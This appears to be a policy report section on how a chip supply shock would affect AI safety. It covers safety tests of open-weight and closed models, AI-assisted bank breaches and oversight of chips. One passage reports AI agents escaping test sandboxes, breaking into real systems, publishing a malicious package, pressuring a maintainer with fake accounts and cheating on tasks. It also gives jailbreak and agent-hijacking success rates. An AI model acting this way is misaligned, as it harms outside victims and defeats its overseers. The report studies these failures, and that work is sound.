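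The card for the language model *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* reports results for knowledge, mathematics, programming and answer quality, but none for safety. The card for a later T-Bank model, *T-pro-it-2.1*, places responsibility for commercial use entirely on whoever deploys it. Both companies may have done unpublished safety tests.

### Where the same armies use larger systems

Away from the front, both armies use AI that runs on servers. Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, microphones and people into a shared map. A platform called Griselda transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts information from group chats. Its founder, who has an interest in a high figure, estimates that it replaces 99% of the human labour. CSIS doesn't name the language models Griselda uses, so this is evidence that large hosted systems are in use, but not that frontier models are.

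Computing power is limited here too. Analysing recorded footage takes so much of it that the Ukrainian team rations its central system. The team saves it for the hardest cases, such as blurred or high-altitude video, and has handed clear footage back to people.

Russia's progress is uneven. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, says that Russia has mainly used AI on the battlefield to analyse data, with mixed results elsewhere. Russian military assessments rate the military's vision and audio systems at 6–9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but its language systems at only 1–3. CSIS reports that commanders spend over 55% of their planning time on documents. A good language model would therefore be very useful to them, but the military has no certified one in operation.

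Developers are trying to fill the gap by adapting Mistral, Qwen and Llama on closed military networks, even though official policy calls for purely Russian technology in defence. Secrecy and a lack of good alternatives therefore seem to matter more here than where a model came from. *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (CNews, 2026) reports that a government working group has proposed the same compromise for hardware, allowing foreign AI chips in critical state systems because Russia has none of its own.

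Two episodes with ordinary software suggest how soldiers might react to losing a hosted AI service. Many Russian units used AlpineQuest, a hiking app that works offline, to plan routes and mark targets. In early 2025 a copy containing spyware spread through unofficial channels and leaked their locations, which shows that locally run software is unsafe if its source can't be trusted.

Russian units also relied on Discord, an American chat service for gamers, to stream drone video and coordinate attacks. Russia banned it in 2024. Volunteers and the military have been working on domestic replacements, but many units kept using Discord through VPNs, which hide a user's location, because they had nothing comparable.

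## Safety tests of the models people would switch to

The last step of the chain is that the models people switch to are less safe than the ones they leave. "Less safe" can mean that a model could do more harm if misused, that it behaves less reliably, or that its developer tested it less before release. A model can be less safe in one of these ways but not the others. A small model that answers every dangerous question may lack the knowledge to help a criminal, and a thoroughly tested frontier model may do serious damage in its rare failures.

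### How the models behave

The most useful tests of behaviour come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the US government's standards agency. CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open-weight models since 2025. Its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

CAISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. Agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those running American frontier models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American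 models.

Nine months later the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 in a simulated office and hid attacks in its emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks ever succeeded. CAISI then used software that keeps producing new attacks and trying them on the model. These attacks took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but not as long as against the closed American ones. The second test is weaker evidence because it covered only one attacker goal and one hiding place.

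GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose. Even the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks made little difference, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when no malicious purpose was stated, it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The sample is small, and a model that refused one such task in five would have an 11% chance of accepting all ten. Security researchers also write exploits for legitimate reasons, so a model that refused all such tasks would be less useful for defence.

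In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. The tests measured how readily the models answered and how detailed the answers were, but not whether they were correct.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, while the closed American models kept their developers' filters. This is a fair comparison of what users of each would get, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models' training from that of the filters. A company that hosted GLM-5.2 could also add filters of its own. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards, so these results understate how far people could misuse one.

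The newest large open-weight models did no better at blocking cyber misuse. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so it matters that others have also found problems. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled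 tests, researchers say* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model also cheated on tasks. Both behaviors make the model less reliable for honest users too.

### How much harm they could do

A model that refuses nothing is still limited by what it can do, and here the closed models are the more dangerous ones. ExploitBench tests models on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 markers for each flaw, depending on how powerful an exploit the model builds. CAISI gives the share of markers that GLM-5.2 and three closed models captured, and its joint test with the UK gives the score for Kimi K3, as CAISI reports:

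| Model | Weights | Share of markers captured |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed, selected users only | 57% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer filters for this test, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. A rough estimate of a model's usefulness to an attacker is its score multiplied by the share of the attacker's tasks it accepts. If the open-weight models accept every task, Opus 4.8 would have to accept 56% (21.4 ÷ 38.1) to be as useful as GLM-5.2 and 84% to be as useful as Kimi K3. This estimate ignores retries after a refusal, but it shows how an open-weight model can score lower and still be more useful to an attacker. As the gap in ability closes, the closed models' filters account for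 more of the difference in usefulness.

The joint test also included a long simulated attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed. Later steps are harder, so these numbers probably understate the gap. Four closed models had finished the whole attack in earlier evaluations, and the best did so in seven of ten attempts.

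Even the strongest models had limits. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-stage corporate intrusion, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in two of ten attempts. No model completed a second simulation, which targeted industrial control systems.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills range from about four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Epoch AI's October estimate for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, based on a cyber version of its combined index.

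Anthropic's tests suggest a shorter lag for GLM-5.3 in building exploits. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes it as close to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3. Epoch's estimate would place GLM-5.3 level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. Both could be right, since Anthropic tested one skill and Epoch's index is broader. Z.ai may also have concentrated on that skill. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 came behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

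Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step up. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. This is a generous measure, though, because it counts attacks the model may have completed only once.

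Epoch AI gives a rare estimate of what such an attack costs. GLM-5.3 built working exploits from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. If computing made up the whole cost and a chip shortage tripled its price, each would cost about $3,000. That would still be cheap for a criminal group, so a shortage probably wouldn't make this kind of attack unaffordable.

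Defenders can use the same abilities. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. It also released a service alongside GLM-5.3 that scans code for such flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on how quickly software companies fix the flaws the models find.

### The South Korean bank breaches

Attackers were already using open-weight models in the autumn of 2026. A series of breaches at South Korean financial firms came to light on September 30. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

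By October 6 officials had counted at least seven affected firms and 68,000 affected people. The Financial Services Commission later reported 16 firms and about 100,000 personal records, according to Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*. Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

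The main primary source is *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) by CrowdStrike, an American security company that found servers linked to the campaign. According to Lee's account of its findings, the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that probes networks for weaknesses on its own. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the cheap open-weight model that dominates OpenRouter. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

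Several headlines linked Claude to the attacks, but Claude Code can run on other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) points out that some of the sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok, and that the published findings don't establish which model powered the others. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) describes the suspect as a 26-year-old in China, but nobody has confirmed the suspect's age. The figure of 26 comes from a CV the attacker asked the tool to write, after first entering a birth date that would make the person 19.

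The breaches show that cheap open-weight models can help with real crime, but they are poor evidence about local use. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller of hosted access, which would mean the model ran in a data centre. Weak defences also contributed. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. Nobody has tested whether a closed model would have refused the work, or whether a smaller model that fits on a home machine could have done it.

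Two other cases are weaker evidence of similar misuse. Axios reports that the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The South Korean firm Genians reports that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky has used local AI tools, including language models, to automate attacks and analyse stolen data. The OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) summarises that report but also mentions GPT-4, which isn't available to download, so the group may have used hosted models for some of the work.

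### Testing before release

According to CAISI, a US government body, Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber skills, agent hijacking or safeguards. CAISI therefore produced much of the public safety evidence on GLM-5.2, three weeks after the model became available to download.

DeepSeek took even longer to publish a safety assessment of R1. It released the model in January 2025 and the assessment that September, in a paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated R1 about as safe as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and safer with the risk controls used in DeepSeek's own service. People who run a downloaded copy don't get those controls.

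Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, and that it published the model's scores on two cyber tests. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models, with no end date. Two weeks may give defenders enough time to find some urgent flaws, but little time to fix them.

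The largest closed developers also score best in independent ratings. For the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asked outside experts to grade eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, received grades in the D range. These grades are only a rough guide to how well a company tested a particular model, because they also cover policies and governance, and because the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI.

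xAI also had a grade in the D range, although its leading models were closed. And OpenAI did unusually thorough tests before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. It trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. As *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports, these versions still performed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. So the amount of testing seems to depend more on the developer than on whether the weights are open. The difficulty in a shortage is that most of the strongest open-weight models come from developers that publish little about safety.

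### Compressed and adapted copies

The version of a model that people run at home has rarely been tested. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits per parameter and checked that this hadn't hurt its results on two tests of knowledge and mathematics, but home copies usually use fewer bits.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three language models and measured eight aspects of trustworthiness, such as privacy, fairness and resistance to hostile prompts. Models quantised to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, and some ethics and fairness scores improved at moderate compression. Trustworthiness fell sharply at 3 bits. Pruning, which removes parameters, reduced trustworthiness more than 4-bit quantisation did.

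These were small models by today's standards, and larger ones may tolerate compression better. If the pattern holds, a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits on a gaming card should behave much like the original. The greater concern is a very large model compressed to fit on a laptop, like the 2-bit copy of DeepSeek V4 Flash. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, so it would take up 160 GB at 4 bits, too much for the largest MacBook Pro, but 80 GB at 2 bits, which would fit. A 2-bit copy would probably lose some of its hacking skill as well as some of its safe behaviour, but there seem to be no published tests of which it would lose faster.

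Further training can weaken safe behaviour even when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of harmless instructions and answers, and tested each with 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's open-weight Llama 2, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could train through OpenAI's service.

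The effect can also extend to subjects unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with security flaws without mentioning the flaws. GPT-4o then gave troubling answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. An open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave such answers much less often.

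In both studies, closed models that users could train were at least as vulnerable as open-weight ones. But companies can adapt open-weight models more freely, as Airbnb and Anysphere have done. A company that adapts a model can retest it, though a user at home is unlikely to.

Some protection can survive further training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers from AISI, removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, so that the models never learned the subject. The models resisted attempts to teach it to them with up to 300 million tokens of text, but they could still use such information when somebody supplied it in the prompt. The developer must filter the data before releasing the model, so this protection depends on the developer wanting to use it.

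### Accidents with well-tested frontier agents

Extensive testing did not prevent serious failures in 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers that agents escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems. One of the OpenAI cases involved Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

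*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic blamed the models as well as the set-up, because the models had dismissed signs that their targets were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

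The UK institute (AISI) had a similar incident with Mythos 5 in July. During a test, the model sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When AISI later replayed the situation, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real and unrelated person. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also reports that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

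These cases are strong evidence that a well-tested model is not necessarily safe. They are weaker evidence of what ordinary customers would face, because the testers had asked for attacks and, in the AISI case, had turned off the model's cyber safeguards. But one failure had a victim outside any such test. Information Age (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

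Weaker models would probably have caused fewer accidents, because breaking into a real system takes skill, and a model that gets stuck at step 11 of an attack does less damage than one that finishes. But the newer open-weight models are skilled enough to cause trouble. The Wired article behind the ChinaTechNews page also links to a report that Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to contain it. Comparing incident counts would be unfair to the closed developers, who run far more agents, watch them more closely and publish some of what goes wrong, whereas an accident on somebody's own machine might never become public.

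### Who would end up with a less safe model

Among the models people would switch to, the large open-weight models of 2026 best fit the description "less safe", because they refuse fewer harmful requests and their developers publish less safety testing. Closed models could still do more harm at full strength, since they were several months ahead. For cyber misuse, the comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 suggests that the open models' lack of refusals may matter more than that lead.

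A chip shock would give criminals little that they lack now. Anyone who wants a capable model with weak safeguards can already download GLM-5.3 or pay someone to host it, as the South Korean attacker apparently did with DeepSeek. Most people who switched to such a model because of a shortage would be ordinary customers, who seldom make the requests that these models handle worst.

Those customers would have more reason to worry about models being hijacked or ignoring instructions. A company whose assistant reads messages from strangers gives attackers a chance to hijack it every day. GLM-5.2 did well against publicly known attacks, which is reassuring, but it did worse against tailored ones, and GLM-5.3 tends to ignore instructions. Customers who switched to an older closed model would still have its filters and so less to worry about, even if it were no more capable than the best open-weight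 model.

The small models that fit on a gaming card are the hardest to judge, because the government tests have concentrated on much larger ones. They are the most likely to state false facts confidently. They can probably do the least harm through misuse, but that could change quickly. Mythos Preview showed in April 2026 that a model could build sophisticated exploits by itself. If small models lag the frontier in this skill by 6 to 12 months, as Epoch found for general ability, one that runs on a gaming card could do the same by about April 2027. A shock that slowed the training of new open-weight models would push that date back.

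## Governance analysis: slower development against weaker oversight

A chip shock would delay frontier models as well as small ones, and that delay is the main reason to think the shock could make AI safer. Developers would start fewer large training runs, so models with new dangerous abilities would arrive later. This would give researchers more time to learn how to control such models and legislatures more time to pass laws about them. However, some people might move from services that a company can monitor to locally run models that nobody can.

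Some people who build or forecast AI already want its development to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They all have in mind a slowdown that someone plans and can adjust, whereas a chip supply shock would be neither planned nor adjustable.

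### How much a shortage would slow the frontier

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by an AI agent's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Let Y be the time horizon, C the computing used for training, E the computing used for experiments and A the efficiency of the algorithms:

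Y = F(A × C) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, ability depends on computing multiplied by efficiency. In the second, experiments produce better algorithms. The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Time horizons and computing both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Together with the equations, these steady rates imply that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of computing would halve the growth of time horizons.

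Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028. Agents that succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time would arrive four years later than on the old trend, and agents that succeed 80% of the time would arrive seven years later.

If computing stopped growing completely, proportional growth would mean no algorithmic progress in the long run. Before then, under the second equation, a fixed set of chips would still produce better algorithms, at a declining rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has been improving about 3.5-fold a year. Assuming β is 1, two years of frozen computing would make algorithms about 3.5 times as efficient, compared with 12 times on the old trend.

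The evidence for this theory is limited. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly steady relationship that weakened somewhat for the largest models. The theory also assumes that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits the search for better algorithms. If AI agents could improve AI software quickly without more chips, a shock would matter less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicts a milder effect, in which limits on computing slow progress somewhat and extra work on algorithms partly makes up for it.

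The LessWrong post *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* estimates that a developer with a tenth of the computing for research and training would progress about six times more slowly, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because software research slows by less than the computing supply shrinks. The post compares two fixed supplies, so its estimate doesn't measure the effect of a halt in deliveries. Most shocks would leave existing chips working, so developers would fall behind their plans gradually. If their computing would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold each year, as Matsuoka assumes, they would have about a tenth of the intended amount after two and a half years.

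Short delays to training achieve much less. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2–3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

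The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues on the same chips. The project expects a much larger effect from a rule that developers wait 60–90 days before using each new model for AI research. The rule would delay the full automation of such research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5–5 months. A shock of a few weeks might therefore do almost nothing for safety, while one lasting years would limit experiments at every developer and could plausibly delay frontier development by years.

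### Old abilities keep getting cheaper

A shock would do less to stop the spread of abilities that frontier models already have, because developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

The highest figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*. For each of several scores on a general test index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training than any earlier model and drew a line through them. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. The individual results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the average isn't very reliable. Leaving out two inefficient models, which a critic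 suggested had inflated the average, lowered it to 44-fold and didn't change the median.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a rate of about 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same. The table applies these rates to the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The last column assumes a gaming card that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second.

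| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed after two years | Time on 1,000 data-centre chips | Years until one gaming card could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 months | 20 |
| 3-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 months | 8.5 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 × 10²³ | 10 days | 4 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 × 10²² | 7 hours | 2.3 |

At the highest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a shortage of advanced chips would soon stop preventing anyone from training a model like this. But the higher estimates come from years of fast growth in computing, and some of the gains depended on that growth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that inventions made between 2012 and 2023 could account for less than a 100-fold improvement at small scales, out of an estimated 22,000-fold. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as training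 runs get larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the improvement would have looked far smaller if computing hadn't grown.

Distillation would also slow down without new frontier models to copy. Training data could keep improving, though, and Epoch thinks better data explains much of the progress. In a long freeze, the slower rates in the table therefore seem more realistic than the faster ones. But even a 3-fold fall each year would bring today's abilities within reach of many more developers.

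### Whether the extra time would help

Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, and thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. If so, even a three-year shortage would be too short to achieve that, though it could still be useful.

A chip shock might also come at a poor time, since nobody could schedule it. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a pause helps most when models are advanced enough to make safety work especially productive, and that pausing too early may gain little. Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments, so they would compete with paying customers for the same chips.

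A shortage does have one advantage over voluntary restraint, which is that it would slow developers whatever their intentions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself, and points out that Amodei's concerns did not lead Anthropic to delay its stock market listing.

Some of the delay could disappear when supply recovered. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on computing leads to a later burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been. New chip plants take years to build and reach full output, so recovery from a physical shock would probably be gradual. An export ban could end much more suddenly.

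### Monitoring and recall

A company that hosts a closed model can log requests, add filters, restrict accounts and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It can also fix a weakness for every user at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the technique that prompted the government's order in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often.

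A developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and users can remove its safeguards more easily, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives some examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred training examples to do something similar. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but the developer could restrict that service afterwards.

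These copies already exist, but a shortage would lead more people to use them and would move some of that use to machines where no company keeps a log.

Open-weight models in someone else's data centre are an intermediate case. The host can keep records, filter requests and close accounts, and a government can order it to do so. But the host can withdraw only its own copy, and a customer who loses access can try another host. Oversight would be easiest if a shortage left most of the chips with a few large cloud companies. Since most users seem more likely to switch to another hosted model than to buy a machine, a shock would probably weaken monitoring less than the ability to recall a model.

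Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that anyone monitors its use, though. The attacker in the South Korean bank breaches apparently used a reseller, which puts another company between the host and the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools that trace harmful models and their actions after release. Such tools could help investigators find a dangerous local user, but they couldn't delete every copy of the model.

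### Why the chip supply chain matters for oversight

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they later decided they needed to. Barnett assumes a plan based on an agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track each new chip. They would also restrict research that undermined the limit and check that other countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models.

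The plan focuses on training because running a finished model takes few chips. If someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model and released it, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips, which Barnett considers much harder.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few firms make them and their key parts. Inspectors could watch those firms' plants and record where each chip goes. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise treats dependence on such a specific supply chain as a major source of leverage.

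Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Smuggled chips may have no formal records, and governments might stockpile chips before a ban or keep them at military sites closed to inspectors. Each country would also have to convince its rivals that it wasn't hiding any. Most AI computing power is still in fairly few large data centres, but a small missing share could be enough to train a large model. The 25,000 chips that could train the 400-billion-parameter model in six weeks are 2.5% of the roughly one million restricted chips that may have reached China.

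Barnett doesn't discuss a supply shock, but the argument suggests that a shock's effects would change over time. At first, tracking would become easier because few new chips would enter the market, although smuggling would be more profitable. Later, governments that had suffered from the shortage would want their own chip plants. Each new chipmaking country would add another government that had to accept inspections. Barnett recommends allowing chipmaking equipment only into countries likely to cooperate, but a country short of chips would have good reason to resist this.

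The effect of new plants on an agreement would depend heavily on where they were built. Additional plants in Arizona and Texas would hardly complicate an agreement that already included the United States. A complete Chinese supply chain, or plants in several countries outside any agreement, would be a much larger problem. Even then, inspectors could track the lithography machines as long as ASML remained the only maker of the most advanced ones. Barnett adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, so this leverage probably wouldn't disappear within a few years of a shock.

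Barnett also suggests selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and giving them access through the cloud instead. A shortage could have much the same result by accident, if the largest companies outbid everyone else.

### Open models as a source of resilience

People who favour open models would see that result as a danger of its own, because a few chip owners would decide who could use AI and at what price. With open weights, any company with suitable chips can offer the same model, so no single developer can cut off a country or a competitor. Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour openness, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, while OpenAI and Anthropic prefer to keep frontier models closed. Commercial interest could explain much of this disagreement, since Nvidia can sell chips to every new host and the closed developers profit from exclusive access.

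Publishing weights spreads power only to people who can run the model. In a shortage, a country without data centres could download the largest open-weight model and still have nowhere to run it. Its people could run small models, which would give them some independence but be less capable. Spreading power doesn't have to conflict with slower development. The AI Futures Project's plan includes both, with more companies and countries sharing control as research slows.

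Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without relying on Z.ai's service, and researchers can study how further training or compression affects a model's safeguards. Closed developers can choose to offer some of this access. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. But Anthropic can end that access, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights. However, a researcher who finds a serious flaw in an open model can't fix it in everyone's copy.

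The resilience argument is the most relevant to a chip shock. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own server can keep using it through a blockade, a price rise or another government's order. But the same independence makes the model impossible to recall, so a criminal's copy would keep working too. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models broaden access and enable new research, but warns that nobody can contain them after release.

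One possible compromise is to leave most releases alone and prepare to act on dangerous ones. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and respond. The cyber abilities of the 2026 models make that preparation more urgent. Any restriction would do little unless it came before a model's release.

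### War and rivalry

The cause of a shock would affect whether the delay improved safety. After an earthquake or a fire at a packaging plant, governments could still cooperate and researchers could still share their work. Barnett expects that a war between the United States and China would make even basic diplomacy on AI infeasible. Both sides might also try harder to build advanced AI, hoping to gain a decisive military advantage.

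*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a worse possibility, in which leaders recognise the military importance of powerful AI during the war. In that case, the post predicts secret government projects, attacks on data centres and "little room for safety research", though it also says mutual sabotage could delay AI significantly. In a comment on the LessWrong post about computing cuts, one reader reports modelling a 90% cut to the leading developer's computing power together with an attack on the supply chain. In the model, this delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years in the United States and China, but by only six months if the disruption came just before training finished. The comment gives too little detail to check the figures. Even if they are right, a long delay under wartime secrecy could produce less safety work than a short one in peacetime.

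Even without a war, rivalry could waste the time gained from slower development. If a shock hurt one country much more than the other, the less affected one might speed up to extend its lead. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while coordinating with China on safety, and opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause research and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

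Rivals have agreed to inspect each other before. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust. Barnett thinks today's leaders are unlikely to accept similar inspections for AI but might if they saw the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

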